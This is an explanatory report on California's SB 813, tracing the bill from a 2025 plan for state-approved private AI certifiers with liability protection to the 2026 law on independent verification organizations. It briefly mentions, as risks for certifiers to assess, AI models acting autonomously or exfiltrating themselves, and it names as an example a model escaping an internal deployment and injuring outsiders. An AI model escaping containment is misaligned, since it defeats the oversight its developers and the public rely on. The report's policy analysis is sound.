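# California's SB 813: independent verification of AI systems and the liability protection it first offered

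## What did SB 813 first propose, and where did the idea come from?

Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), by State Senator Jerry McNerney, is a California measure on the independent assessment of artificial intelligence. Its first version stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). A rewritten version became law on September 9, 2026, without the protection from lawsuits that the first had offered AI developers.

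Under the 2025 version of SB 813, developers could choose to have a private, state-approved body check an AI system against safety standards. If the system passed and later injured someone, its developer would have a defense in court. This defense was valuable because negligence law lets injured people sue whoever hurt them by failing to take reasonable care. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, notes that this law applies to AI companies in California as it does to everyone else.

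### From a vetoed bill to private certifiers

The year before SB 813 was introduced, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the Legislature had passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to adopt safeguards against critical harms, and would have created a state body to oversee them. *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, an article in The Dispatch by the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, lists audits, reporting and kill switches among the bill's requirements. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether a model's cost and the amount of computing used to train it were the right basis for regulation, and said that methods for handling catastrophic risk were changing fast.

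The idea of having private bodies regulate AI predates SB 813. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described "regulatory markets": the government licenses several private regulators, and each company must choose one but may switch. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, adapted their scheme to the few firms that build the most capable systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that a legislature set up a commission to license private standards bodies. A developer could opt in to one of them, meet its published standards for safety and security, and submit to an annual audit. In return, nobody could bring a tort claim (a suit for injury or damage) against the developer over what other people did with its models. Ball reasoned that AI is becoming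 a platform like the telephone network, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also saw no natural limit to the liability of a firm that sells intelligence.

A developer lost the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also did not cover claims under civil rights, consumer protection or other statutes, ordinary corporate matters such as workplace injuries, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped from an internal deployment and injured outsiders. Ball excluded self-driving cars, robots and drones. He was also open to a weaker version in which the protection would shrink or disappear once an incident passed some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

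McNerney's first version of SB 813 was broader than Ball's proposal. Its defense covered injury and property damage from any certified AI model or application, with intentional misconduct as the only exception. The bill gave the role of Ball's commission to the Attorney General.

Ball wrote his paper while he was a fellow of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. (In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it.) The title page lists the fellowship first among his posts and states that the views are his alone. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief strategic officer. On the page that carries an open letter for the bill, Fathom's *The Merits of SB 813*, the group says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI laboratories. It doesn't name any donors there.

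Senator Jerry McNerney announced the proposal on March 26, 2025. In his office's press release, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, he presented it as a "third-way" model, in which independent experts would write the standards and the state would accredit the experts. A week earlier, a working group on frontier AI, convened at Newsom's request, had recommended third-party assessments. Hadfield, Ball and Freedman all praised the bill in the release. It lists George Mason University as Ball's affiliation, but not Fathom, so readers couldn't tell from the release whether he had any tie to the sponsor.

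The release calls SB 813 new legislation, but the bill number dates from February 21. Until March 26, it belonged to a proposal that occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven. The amendments in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) replaced all of that text with a chapter on AI. California legislators often reuse a bill number this way once the deadline for new bills has passed. Ball's paper came out in April, slightly after the AI text, so it is better read as the long argument for a plan already under way than as the draft the bill's authors worked from.

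### How a private body would have become a certifier

The March text called the certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs, and authorized the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, to designate them. Any private entity could apply. McNerney's office described the MROs as nonprofits whose standards would be public, but the text required neither.

An applicant began by writing a plan. It had to explain how the body would audit AI models, and applications built on them, to verify that a developer had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices both before and after release. The plan also had to address certain grave risks by name:

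- cybersecurity threats;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- malign persuasion;
- model autonomy and exfiltration, meaning models that act on their own or get out of the systems that are supposed to contain them.

Much of the rest of the plan covered what would happen after certification. The bill left each applicant to propose how long a certificate would last, how large a model update would require a new one, and what developers must tell the MRO about incidents and newly detected risks. The applicant also had to say how it would protect whistleblowers at certified companies and what it would do if a company stopped meeting the requirements after passing. Other parts of the plan described how the applicant would gather data for public reporting without exposing trade secrets, how it would deal with federal and other states' authorities, and whether it would hire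 outside "security vendors" for work such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An applicant could limit its plan to one segment of the market.

The Attorney General then had to decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk." The criteria were the qualifications of the applicant's staff, the rigor of its evaluation methods, its prospects of developing measurable standards, its independence from the AI industry, and any market segment it served. The Attorney General could not modify a plan and had to designate at least one MRO.

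Once designated, an MRO would carry out its plan, certify whatever met its requirements and decertify whatever did not. The March text did not make clear whether a certificate belonged to a company or a product, and McNerney agreed to amendments under which MROs would certify specific models and applications. Each year the MRO would report to the Legislature and the Attorney General on what AI models could do, the risks and benefits it had observed, whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate, and its aggregate assessment results. The report would also list any remedies the MRO had prescribed and whether the developers had complied. The MRO would have to keep its documents for ten years.

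A designation lasted three years, after which the MRO could apply for another. The Attorney General could revoke it earlier on any of five grounds:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the MRO systematically failed to follow the plan;
- a material change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- its methods had become obsolete as the technology moved on;
- a model or application that it had certified caused significant harm.

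### The case for handing the work to private bodies

The only listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. In the open letter, scholars and researchers in AI and technology policy called the framework novel and promising. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a letter of support from academics and civil society experts, who argue that nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do or when, and that traditional agencies struggle to regulate a technology that keeps changing. They say independent experts could devise strong standards and still answer to the government.

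Ball gave further reasons for having private bodies, rather than a government agency, oversee AI. He wrote that agencies adopt new technology late, though whoever oversees AI will need AI to do it, and that legislatures underfund them. His example was the federal Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little money, even though both parties support the controls. Philanthropists, he wrote, were ready to pay for AI oversight. He argued that a neutral private body could receive information that companies will not share with each other for fear of antitrust investigations, or with a regulator that might use it against them. He also worried that lobbyists would need to influence only one agency, and he was at least as concerned about professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, as about AI companies.

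The argument that private certifiers would move faster than government is stronger than the argument that they would have more expertise. Ball conceded in a footnote that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able people, and he declined to count recruitment among the problems unique to government. The bill's findings cite opinion research in which most people doubted that government alone could set guardrails for AI. This research measures public confidence and is not evidence of whether private certifiers would do better. McNerney's office stated that similar models had succeeded in other industries but named none.

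### Objections to private certifiers, and the replies

Groups that seldom agree opposed SB 813. They included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, as well as the Consumer Attorneys of California and a coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity.

The Judiciary Committee's staff feared that MROs would compete for clients by making it easier to pass. The only penalty in the bill for a lax MRO was the loss of its designation. Leicht compared MROs to the credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

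Ball had foreseen this and proposed a collective penalty. If the government revoked a certifier's license, every company that the certifier covered would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier, since another client's disaster could end its own protection too. The mechanism is clever, but the March text did not spell it out. A court might have inferred that certificates lapsed when an MRO lost its designation, because an MRO was by definition a body that the Attorney General had designated. The penalty is also so heavy that an official might never use it. Ball called it a blunt instrument, fit only for serious misconduct. With just a few MROs, revoking one could strip protection from a large part of the industry, so ordinary laxity would probably go unpunished.

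Another concern was whether applicants would be independent of the AI industry. The bill called for each applicant to audit its own board, funding, resources and use of civil society representatives every year and send the findings to the Attorney General, but it set no minimum standard of independence. Ball's paper offers stricter measures that were not in the March text: making staff sell their holdings in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the share of staff with an industry background.

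McNerney made a partial concession on this point in the May 1 version. It required the Attorney General to adopt conflict-of-interest rules for MROs, including reports on their directors and donors and disclosure of what they earned from certification, according to the staff summary in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). However, the self-audit remained, the text required disclosure without forbidding any particular tie, and the strictness of the rules would have depended on regulations not yet written.

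Fathom told the committee's staff that probably only a handful of entities, itself included, had the expertise to qualify as an MRO. The coalition doubted that any American body except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. Fathom's refusal of corporate donations counts against the charge that AI companies were behind the bill. It does not settle the concern that Fathom was promoting a market in which it hoped to operate, because developers' certification fees are not donations.

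Several groups doubted that the Attorney General's office had the staff or technical knowledge to judge an MRO's plan, and the bill set out no way of monitoring an MRO beyond the self-audit and the annual report. The Attorney General could accept or refuse a plan but not modify it. The coalition pointed out that the duty to designate at least one MRO seemed to apply even if every applicant fell short.

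Ball wanted the overseer to issue licenses, investigate and revoke licenses, but to have no broad authority to make rules, so that politics would not influence the standards. His overseer was a commission with technical members. A state version might include the Attorney General, leaders of public research universities and appointees from the research community. SB 813 kept many of these limits but dropped the commission. The May version restored some control by directing the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for plans. It also allowed fees on applicants and MROs to cover the office's costs. Staff of the California Senate Appropriations Committee still described the cost to the state's Department of Justice as unknown and potentially significant.

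Industry made the opposite complaint from the coalition. TechNet argued that the bill underrepresented companies, and that academics working without them would favor public disclosures over the internal testing that makes products safe. It preferred to build on established standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the American National Standards Institute, and noted that California's air quality and motor vehicle agencies already work through such bodies. The Chamber of Commerce objected that terms like "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning. The bill defines neither term, so this objection is hard to answer from the text. TechNet's complaint about exclusion is weaker, because the bill directed the Attorney General to weigh independence but did not bar people with industry experience. Ball admitted that some of the people who know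 enough to inspect frontier AI will have come from the companies that build it, and may still hold a financial stake in them.

Another precedent comes from finance. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, compares MROs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees securities brokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA grew out of voluntary associations to which the government gradually gave formal powers. In 2024, at the preliminary stage of a case, a federal appeals court found that a brokerage would probably win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the Commission had a chance to review the decision. Reason Foundation describes the ruling more broadly, as a holding that FINRA had exceeded its authority by expelling the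 brokerage without adequate government oversight. An MRO's only sanction was to withdraw a certificate that a developer had chosen to seek, so the case would have become a close parallel only if later legislation had given MROs power over companies that never signed up.

In The Dispatch, Leicht objected to private oversight itself, not just to the design of MROs. He argued that a government that leaves the inspection of AI to private bodies loses its reason to understand the technology, and its ability to govern weakens. Trading oversight for liability protection also works only if companies fear lawsuits, so anyone who relies on this bargain has an interest in leaving liability law unreformed. Private oversight also mostly works after the harm is done. A company that believes its next model will change history may not care about a lawsuit, and no MRO could stop it from releasing the model.

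Parts of Leicht's argument go too far. A developer who isn't deterred by lawsuits wouldn't be deterred by ordinary negligence law either, with or without MROs. Certification was also not purely retrospective, since every plan had to cover practices before release, and the annual reports would have given the state information about AI models that it otherwise lacked. But Leicht was right that the bill did not let an MRO or the Attorney General halt a dangerous release, and did not require developers to seek certification. He wanted private certifiers only alongside a government that was building its own expertise, and SB 813 in 2025 set aside no money for that.

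## How would certification have protected developers in court, and why did the bill stall in 2025?

Certification under SB 813 was voluntary, and the main incentive for developers to seek it was protection from lawsuits. McNerney's bill contained two different forms of that protection within about five weeks. The first would have defeated most injury claims outright, while the second would have changed very little in court.

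### From a defense to a presumption

The bill's March 26 text made certification an affirmative defense, meaning it could defeat a claim even if the person suing had otherwise proved their case. A defendant sued for injury or property damage had to prove that an MRO had certified the AI model or application at the time of the injury. The defense applied to all such claims except those of intentional misconduct.

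A defendant could have proved this with a certificate and a date. A judge could probably have ended many cases before trial, without anyone examining how carefully the developer had worked. Reason Foundation described this as limited protection that rewarded developers who could demonstrate a genuine, documented effort to meet the standards. An MRO might have looked for such an effort, but the March text did not require a court to do so.

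Because the clause also did not specify who could use the defense, it covered any defendant in a suit over a certified system, including a business that had merely bought and used the system. Read literally, it even covered an MRO that a victim sued for certifying carelessly. Ball's much narrower safe harbor protected only developers, and only against claims over other people's misuse of their models.

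After California Senate Judiciary Committee staff objected to the defense, McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true until someone produces contrary evidence. Under the May 1 text, a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The official digest on Plural's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2025), describes the presumption as applying only in suits against a developer.

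### A pedestrian's death under three sets of rules

The Judiciary Committee's analyst tested the March clause on a hypothetical case. A developer gets certification for an AI application that drives cars and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems with the software but sends the vehicles onto public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The same case also shows how the May text, which the analyst did not consider, differed from the March text and from ordinary law.

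Under ordinary negligence law, the pedestrian's family would have a strong case against the fleet owner, which knew of the danger and used the software anyway. Their case against the developer is harder to judge, because the example does not describe how the developer designed or tested the software. A fault in a program does not prove that its maker was careless, and Section 521 of the California Evidence Code (2025) puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that someone failed to take care. The family would need evidence of carelessness, such as the developer skipping an obvious test or ignoring customers' warnings. The developer could cite its certificate in its defense, and could also blame the fleet owner for using software the owner knew was faulty.

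Under the March text, the family would probably lose against both the developer and the fleet owner. The developer's carelessness would not matter, because the application was certified on the day of the crash. The fleet owner could use the same certificate, even though it had seen the problems itself. To overcome the defense, the family would have to show intentional misconduct, which the bill did not define. The analyst called intent "an extremely high bar" and assumed that the family could not meet it. That is the likelier outcome, since a company that ignores a risk does not usually mean to kill anyone. But the exception covered intentional misconduct, not just intentional injury, so the family could argue that knowingly sending out dangerous cars qualified, and a court might have let the claim against the fleet owner proceed.

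The May text would have restored the family's case against the fleet owner, because the presumption protected only developers. If the fleet owner had built its own application on top of the software, it might have counted as a developer too. The family could then have countered the presumption with evidence that the fleet owner knew of the faults. In the case against the original developer, the court would have started by presuming that the developer took reasonable care. The family would then have had to produce evidence of carelessness, which they would have needed even without the presumption.

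### How little the presumption would have changed

California law has two kinds of rebuttable presumption. One kind, governed by Evidence Code section 604, requires a jury to assume the presumed fact until someone introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding. The jury then disregards the presumption and decides from the evidence. For example, the law presumes that a properly mailed letter arrived. If the addressee denies receiving it, the presumption disappears and the jury decides whether it arrived.

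The other kind of presumption shifts the burden of proof, so the party it operates against must prove that the presumed fact is untrue. Under Evidence Code section 605, this kind covers presumptions that serve a public policy beyond settling the case at hand, such as favoring the validity of marriages.

It is unclear which kind of presumption SB 813 would have created. The bill was meant to encourage certification, a public policy goal that suggests a shift in the burden of proof. But the bill said the presumption could be overcome by introducing contrary evidence, which sounds more like section 604.

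In an ordinary negligence case, the type of presumption would hardly have mattered. If it lasted only until the family produced evidence of carelessness, they would have removed it with the evidence they had to present anyway. If it put the burden of proof on them, it would have changed nothing, because they already had that burden under section 521. In its official 1965 comment on the Evidence Code, which Ford Motor Co. (2020) included as an exhibit to a court filing, a legislative committee wrote that when a party already has the same burden of proof, the presumption "can have no effect on the case" and the judge should not instruct the jury about it.

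California courts once gave such presumptions more force. In *Speck v. Sarver* (1942), a California Supreme Court case about a head-on collision, the defendants had to prove that the plaintiffs had also been careless. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumed the plaintiffs had been careful, and that this presumption was itself a kind of evidence. The majority held that the judge was wrong to give this instruction but that it did no harm. Justice Traynor wrote in dissent that a presumption is meaningless against a party who already has the burden of proof, and that jurors who may weigh it as evidence can prefer it to any amount of real proof.

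The Evidence Code of 1965 settled the matter largely as Traynor wanted. It provides that a presumption is not evidence, and section 521 replaced the old presumption that people take ordinary care. The drafters reasoned that the old rule had only assigned the burden of proof and had never been a true presumption. The May text of SB 813 would have brought back a similar presumption for certified developers.

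The presumption might still have mattered in unusual cases. Sometimes the law lets a plaintiff establish negligence without showing what the defendant did wrong. For instance, if someone leaves undamaged goods with a warehouse and they come back damaged, the warehouse must prove it was not negligent. If a court had applied a similar rule to an AI accident, a presumption in the developer's favor could have required the plaintiff to find direct evidence of carelessness. A judge might also have read the phrase about evidence "the court finds contrary" as permission to decide how convincing the plaintiff's evidence was, which is normally the jury's job.

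The change from a defense to a presumption mattered more for strict product liability claims. Ball defines strict liability as liability that applies regardless of how much care the developer took. A presumption of reasonable care does not help against such a claim, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. The March defense was not limited to negligence claims, so it would have blocked a strict liability claim too. Lawyers dispute whether software on its own counts as a product, but in the pedestrian's case the software was part of a car, so the family would have had a better chance of bringing a claim over a defective product. Under the May text, the developer's certificate would not have defeated that claim.

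### Would protection from lawsuits have made developers more careful?

Supporters expected legal certainty to persuade companies to accept a stricter standard of care than the law otherwise required. The findings in the California Legislature's March text predict that lower litigation risk would encourage investment, and that certification would become a competitive advantage and start "a race to the top" on safety. The law firm Pillsbury called the March defense a "certification shield" and suggested that companies consider certification when planning their legal defense and insurance.

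Ball made the fullest case against relying on lawsuits. If negligence law governs how companies develop the most capable AI, he argued, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real standards, covering whatever accidents happen to reach court. One bad ruling could set the American industry back while it competes with China. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example was Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, the easiest target would be Anthropic, however little it was to blame.

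He saw a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can always apply stronger safeguards to a model it keeps on its own servers, so a plaintiff could always argue that releasing the model openly was careless. The developer would in effect be liable no matter what it did.

These are serious objections to having juries set the standards for frontier AI, but they do not justify a defense as broad as the one in the March text. Ball himself thought tort law was reasonably well suited to harm from how people and businesses use AI, including in autonomous vehicles. He would have let the pedestrian's family sue the fleet owner.

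Ball also argued that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently. By his figures, victims receive about half of the money awarded in injury litigation, compared with an estimated 85 percent of the money in the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. But that program gives injured people another way to be paid. SB 813 had no compensation fund, so under the March text a victim whose suit failed because of the defense might have received nothing.

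The Judiciary Committee's analyst argued that immunity would weaken both purposes of liability, which are to compensate people for injuries that others caused and to deter companies from carelessness. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks beyond what its MRO required. A business using the system would have a reason not to look for risks at all, because knowing about a danger could later help prove intentional misconduct. The analyst also warned that if a certified companion chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the user's family might be unable to sue, even if the Legislature passed SB 243, a separate bill that would have given them a right to do so.

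The coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two other groups worried that a developer under competitive pressure could recklessly cut corners and still keep its protection. In its example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability if the drone's AI was certified and the developer had not meant to shoot down the plane, even if the Attorney General was already moving to remove the MRO's designation or the MRO had begun to decertify the developer. The coalition wanted the Legislature simply to require AI developers to accept regulation, as it does with other potentially dangerous products.

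Certified developers would still have had some reason to stay careful. Every MRO's plan had to cover practices after release, and a developer that fell short could lose its certificate and its defense against claims over later injuries. It could also lose customers, who avoid products with a reputation for hurting people. But the defense depended on the certificate in force on the day of the injury, so a developer could remain protected while its MRO was still investigating. The argument that certification would remove the reason to be careful is hard to answer for the fleet owner, which would have received the full benefit of the certificate without promising an MRO anything.

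The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that developers did not need the defense, because courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. If an MRO wrote good standards, a company could cite its compliance as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and a court could hold other companies to the same standards. In the group's view, meeting poor standards should not shield a company from liability.

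The March defense would have changed the outcome only where a certified defendant would otherwise have lost. Supporters could see those cases as mistakes by inexpert juries, while the Consumer Attorneys saw them as cases where the certifier had missed something, which is when a victim most needs a court. Neither side offered evidence of how often each would happen, and there was none to collect because no MROs existed.

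The May text met most of the opponents' objections to the defense, but it gave developers much less reason to seek certification. The analyst had suggested that developers might seek it just to gain the trust of customers and government buyers. If so, the bill could have worked without any change to liability law, but otherwise a presumption with so little effect was unlikely to attract many developers.

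### The votes and the cost estimate

The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29, 2025, and approved it with the agreed amendments. According to LegiScan, the vote was 10 to 0, with three members absent. The amendments replaced the March defense, so the vote does not show support for it.

The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what legislation would cost the state. On May 12 the committee voted 7 to 0 to place it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee later considers together to decide which will advance. The vote was procedural, not a judgment on the bill's merits.

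The staff of the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected the bill to put pressure on the trial courts, in addition to the unknown cost of designating MROs. They estimated that staffing a courtroom for an eight-hour day cost about $10,500 and warned that cases lasting more than ten days could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also suggested that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise wouldn't. Their reasoning is hard to follow, because the presumption favored developers and gave plaintiffs nothing. Their prediction of more complex proceedings is more plausible, since lawyers would have had to argue over what the new presumption meant.

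On May 23 the committee held the bill, which kept it from reaching the Senate floor that year. LegiScan's history lists only "Held in committee and under submission," so the record doesn't show whether cost, opposition or something else decided the matter. The bill could still advance in 2026, the second year of California's two-year legislative session.

In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that the group would try again in 2026 with a refined SB 813, which would have input from a variety of groups and offer a different type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*). He also expected similar bills in two other states, which he declined to name. Companies would still volunteer for certification, now from an "independent verification organization," and would have to meet a heightened standard of care in a particular area of risk, such as children's safety. In return,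 they would receive protection from some legal risk. Freedman said some risk would remain in the system, but "less risk than the industry standard." He also predicted that bodies certifying AI safety would emerge whatever the states did, but said they would work much better if lawmakers set specific targets for them.

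## What became law in 2026, and what was dropped?

When McNerney revived SB 813 on January 5, 2026, he dropped the liability clause. Freedman had told Axios to expect a different type of legal protection, but the new text contained none. By the end of August, McNerney had also removed certification, a state commission and official safety standards. The law that Newsom signed lets the state recognize expert AI auditors, whom developers may choose to hire.

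### January: a commission and no liability clause

The January text renamed the private certifiers independent verification organizations, or IVOs. It moved the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) would set up the commission, and the governor would appoint six of its eight members. Members could not work for companies that develop or deploy AI, or take a job with an IVO within a year of leaving the commission. The new arrangement was closer to the expert commission in Ball's paper, and it addressed the complaint that the Attorney General's office lacked technical knowledge.

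An IVO would otherwise have worked much like an MRO, but applicants would have had to address only the risks in their own field of expertise, instead of the grave risks named in the 2025 text. For each risk, they would have had to define an acceptable level and set measurable targets. This partly answered the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about vague terms, although each IVO would have written its own definition.

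The liability clause was no longer in the bill by January 2026, but official documents make this easy to miss. The Senate floor analysis of January 23 repeats the cost estimate from May 2025, including its warning that a rebuttable presumption could burden the courts. But the analysis lists no presumption among the bill's provisions, and neither does the official digest of the January text, which BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) reproduces. The analysis for the final vote in August still includes the warning.

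Without the liability clause, developers had less reason to seek certification. TechNet wrote that the framework "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails." Fathom in effect replied by comparing IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the federal government's cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED ratings for green buildings. The accounting board is a poor comparison because securities regulators require listed companies to follow its rules. LEED is closer, since many builders seek its ratings for reputation.

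The opponents listed in the floor analysis still included the Consumer Attorneys of California and the other groups that had fought the liability clause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute were new to the list. The analysis quoted only TechNet, so it is unclear how many of the others objected to the new text. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill 5 to 2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 31 to 7 five days later.

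### June and July: standards written by the state

On June 16 McNerney amended the bill so that the commission would write the standards and private auditors would apply them. This reversed one of the bill's founding ideas. Supporters had wanted private bodies to write the standards because they thought government was too slow. The amendment also dropped certification.

The commission would write two tiers of standards. Auditors would use a "minimum compliance standard" to check whether an AI system met the requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went well beyond those requirements. For example, California already requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A minimum standard might have set out how to check that the protocol existed and worked, and an advanced one might have measured how well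 it protected users. Only IVOs would assess systems against the advanced standards. In their analysis for the July 1 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called IVOs "effectively super-auditors."

The June text would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. That bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state registry of AI auditors. In practice, the registry also depended on McNerney's commission, which was to write the procedures for removing auditors from it.

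The committee's staff gave the best argument for the bill as groundwork for AI audits. Legislators had repeatedly proposed requiring independent audits of AI, but none of those requirements had become law. In opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must use, and how they are held accountable. SB 813 would begin to supply those rules.

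Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supported the bill on similar grounds. It wanted the state to set goals, such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts to verify whether AI systems met them. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, would support the bill only if the Legislature shared the power to appoint commissioners. McNerney agreed to give one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee.

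The Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission itself, arguing that seven people, the number in the June text, could not know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies, by contrast, bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. The objection about expertise is somewhat weaker because the bill directed the commission to consider existing standards and convene working groups. But the commissioners would still have had to choose among those standards and keep them current, and the committee's staff suggested giving them more support.

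TechNet complained instead that companies could face several conflicting sets of best practices, because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes.

The committee approved the bill 11 to 2, with amendments that added a clause about lawsuits over harm from AI. Under the clause, an auditor's compliance with one of the commission's published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The staff attributed this and other changes to feedback from stakeholders but did not say who had asked for the clause.

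### August: the commission disappears

Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated on August 5 that the commission would have ongoing costs, probably totaling tens of millions of dollars. The commission would need outside AI experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards, as well as new staff and office space. The committee put the bill on its suspense file that day and approved it 11 to 3 on August 13, with amendments that kept the commission but removed the condition that AB 1405 also pass.

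On August 24 McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards. GovOps would choose the IVOs, and each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The official analyses do not explain the change. Cost is the most likely reason, given the cost estimate from less than three weeks earlier. The change also resolved the Chamber's objection to a seven-member body.

The August 24 text barred an IVO from financial, operational or management dependence on the company it was assessing. Amendments two days later produced the final rule, which bars operational and management dependence but allows the company to pay the IVO. A strict ban on financial dependence might have been unworkable for auditors who depend on their clients' fees. But the Assembly's last floor analysis overstates the rule by describing IVOs as "financially independent."

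The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the same day. LegiScan lists the Senate vote as 37 to 0 in its bill history and 39 to 0 in its roll call list. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office that night, *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also gives the Senate vote as 37 to 0 but puts the Assembly vote at 53 to 4. Members adding their votes after the first count could explain both discrepancies.

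### What GovOps and the IVOs must do

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives GovOps until January 1, 2028, to produce three things:

- requirements for applying to become an IVO;
- criteria for deciding which applicants qualify;
- procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and provide any documents GovOps needs to check the application. GovOps must consider at least whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, whether they have enough technical experts, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are independent of the companies they assess.

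An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report. However, the company still chooses and pays its assessor and can hire a more lenient one next time, a problem the Judiciary Committee's staff saw in 2025. Companies have less reason to seek leniency than under the March 2025 text, because a favorable assessment no longer defeats a lawsuit.

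GovOps must have procedures for considering six kinds of misconduct or failure when it decides whether to suspend an IVO or end its designation. The six include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The law sets no fines, so losing the designation is the only penalty it creates for a careless IVO.

GovOps must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must report the groups' findings to the Legislature, but the law sets no separate deadline for this. GovOps must also publish its requirements and criteria, review them regularly, and align them with existing auditing standards where practicable. The alignment requirement partly addresses the industry's fear of a separate California system.

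Each IVO must send GovOps and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to the information in its application, along with any governance or funding changes that affect its independence. An IVO may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify any redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

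The Legislature will learn much less from these reports than it would have from an MRO's, because an IVO has to report how it works but not what it finds.

### What the law does not do

Nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The law also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, and that the state does not endorse any AI system. The law makes independent assessments easier to arrange and perhaps more credible, but it does not ensure that any will take place, although McNerney said in the release on the bill's passage that SB 813 "will ensure the creation of independent, third-party assessments."

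The final text also does not clearly require GovOps to designate any IVO. The 2025 and January 2026 texts required the state to designate at least one body. The final text requires GovOps to prepare the application process and is written on the assumption that designations will follow, but it sets no minimum number and no date for the first one. This addresses the 2025 objection that the state might have to approve an unfit applicant, but it also means GovOps could meet its 2028 deadline before any IVO exists.

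The law appropriates no money, according to its official digest. The January text included the power to charge applicants fees, but this was removed in June. GovOps will have to use its existing budget unless the Legislature funds the work separately.

Some descriptions of the law are out of date. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, which the site last verified on September 15, 2026, describes SB 813 as establishing the California AI Standards and Safety Commission and letting it charge fees. The enacted text on the same page contains neither provision.

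### The pedestrian's case under the final law

The clause about lawsuits survived the August cuts, but one important word changed. It originally covered audits that followed a standard "published" under the law, meaning one of the commission's. Because the final law has no commission to publish standards, it refers instead to a standard "identified" under the law. GovOps must identify existing standards while developing its criteria, but it is unclear whether every standard it considers will count, or only those it adopts in some way.

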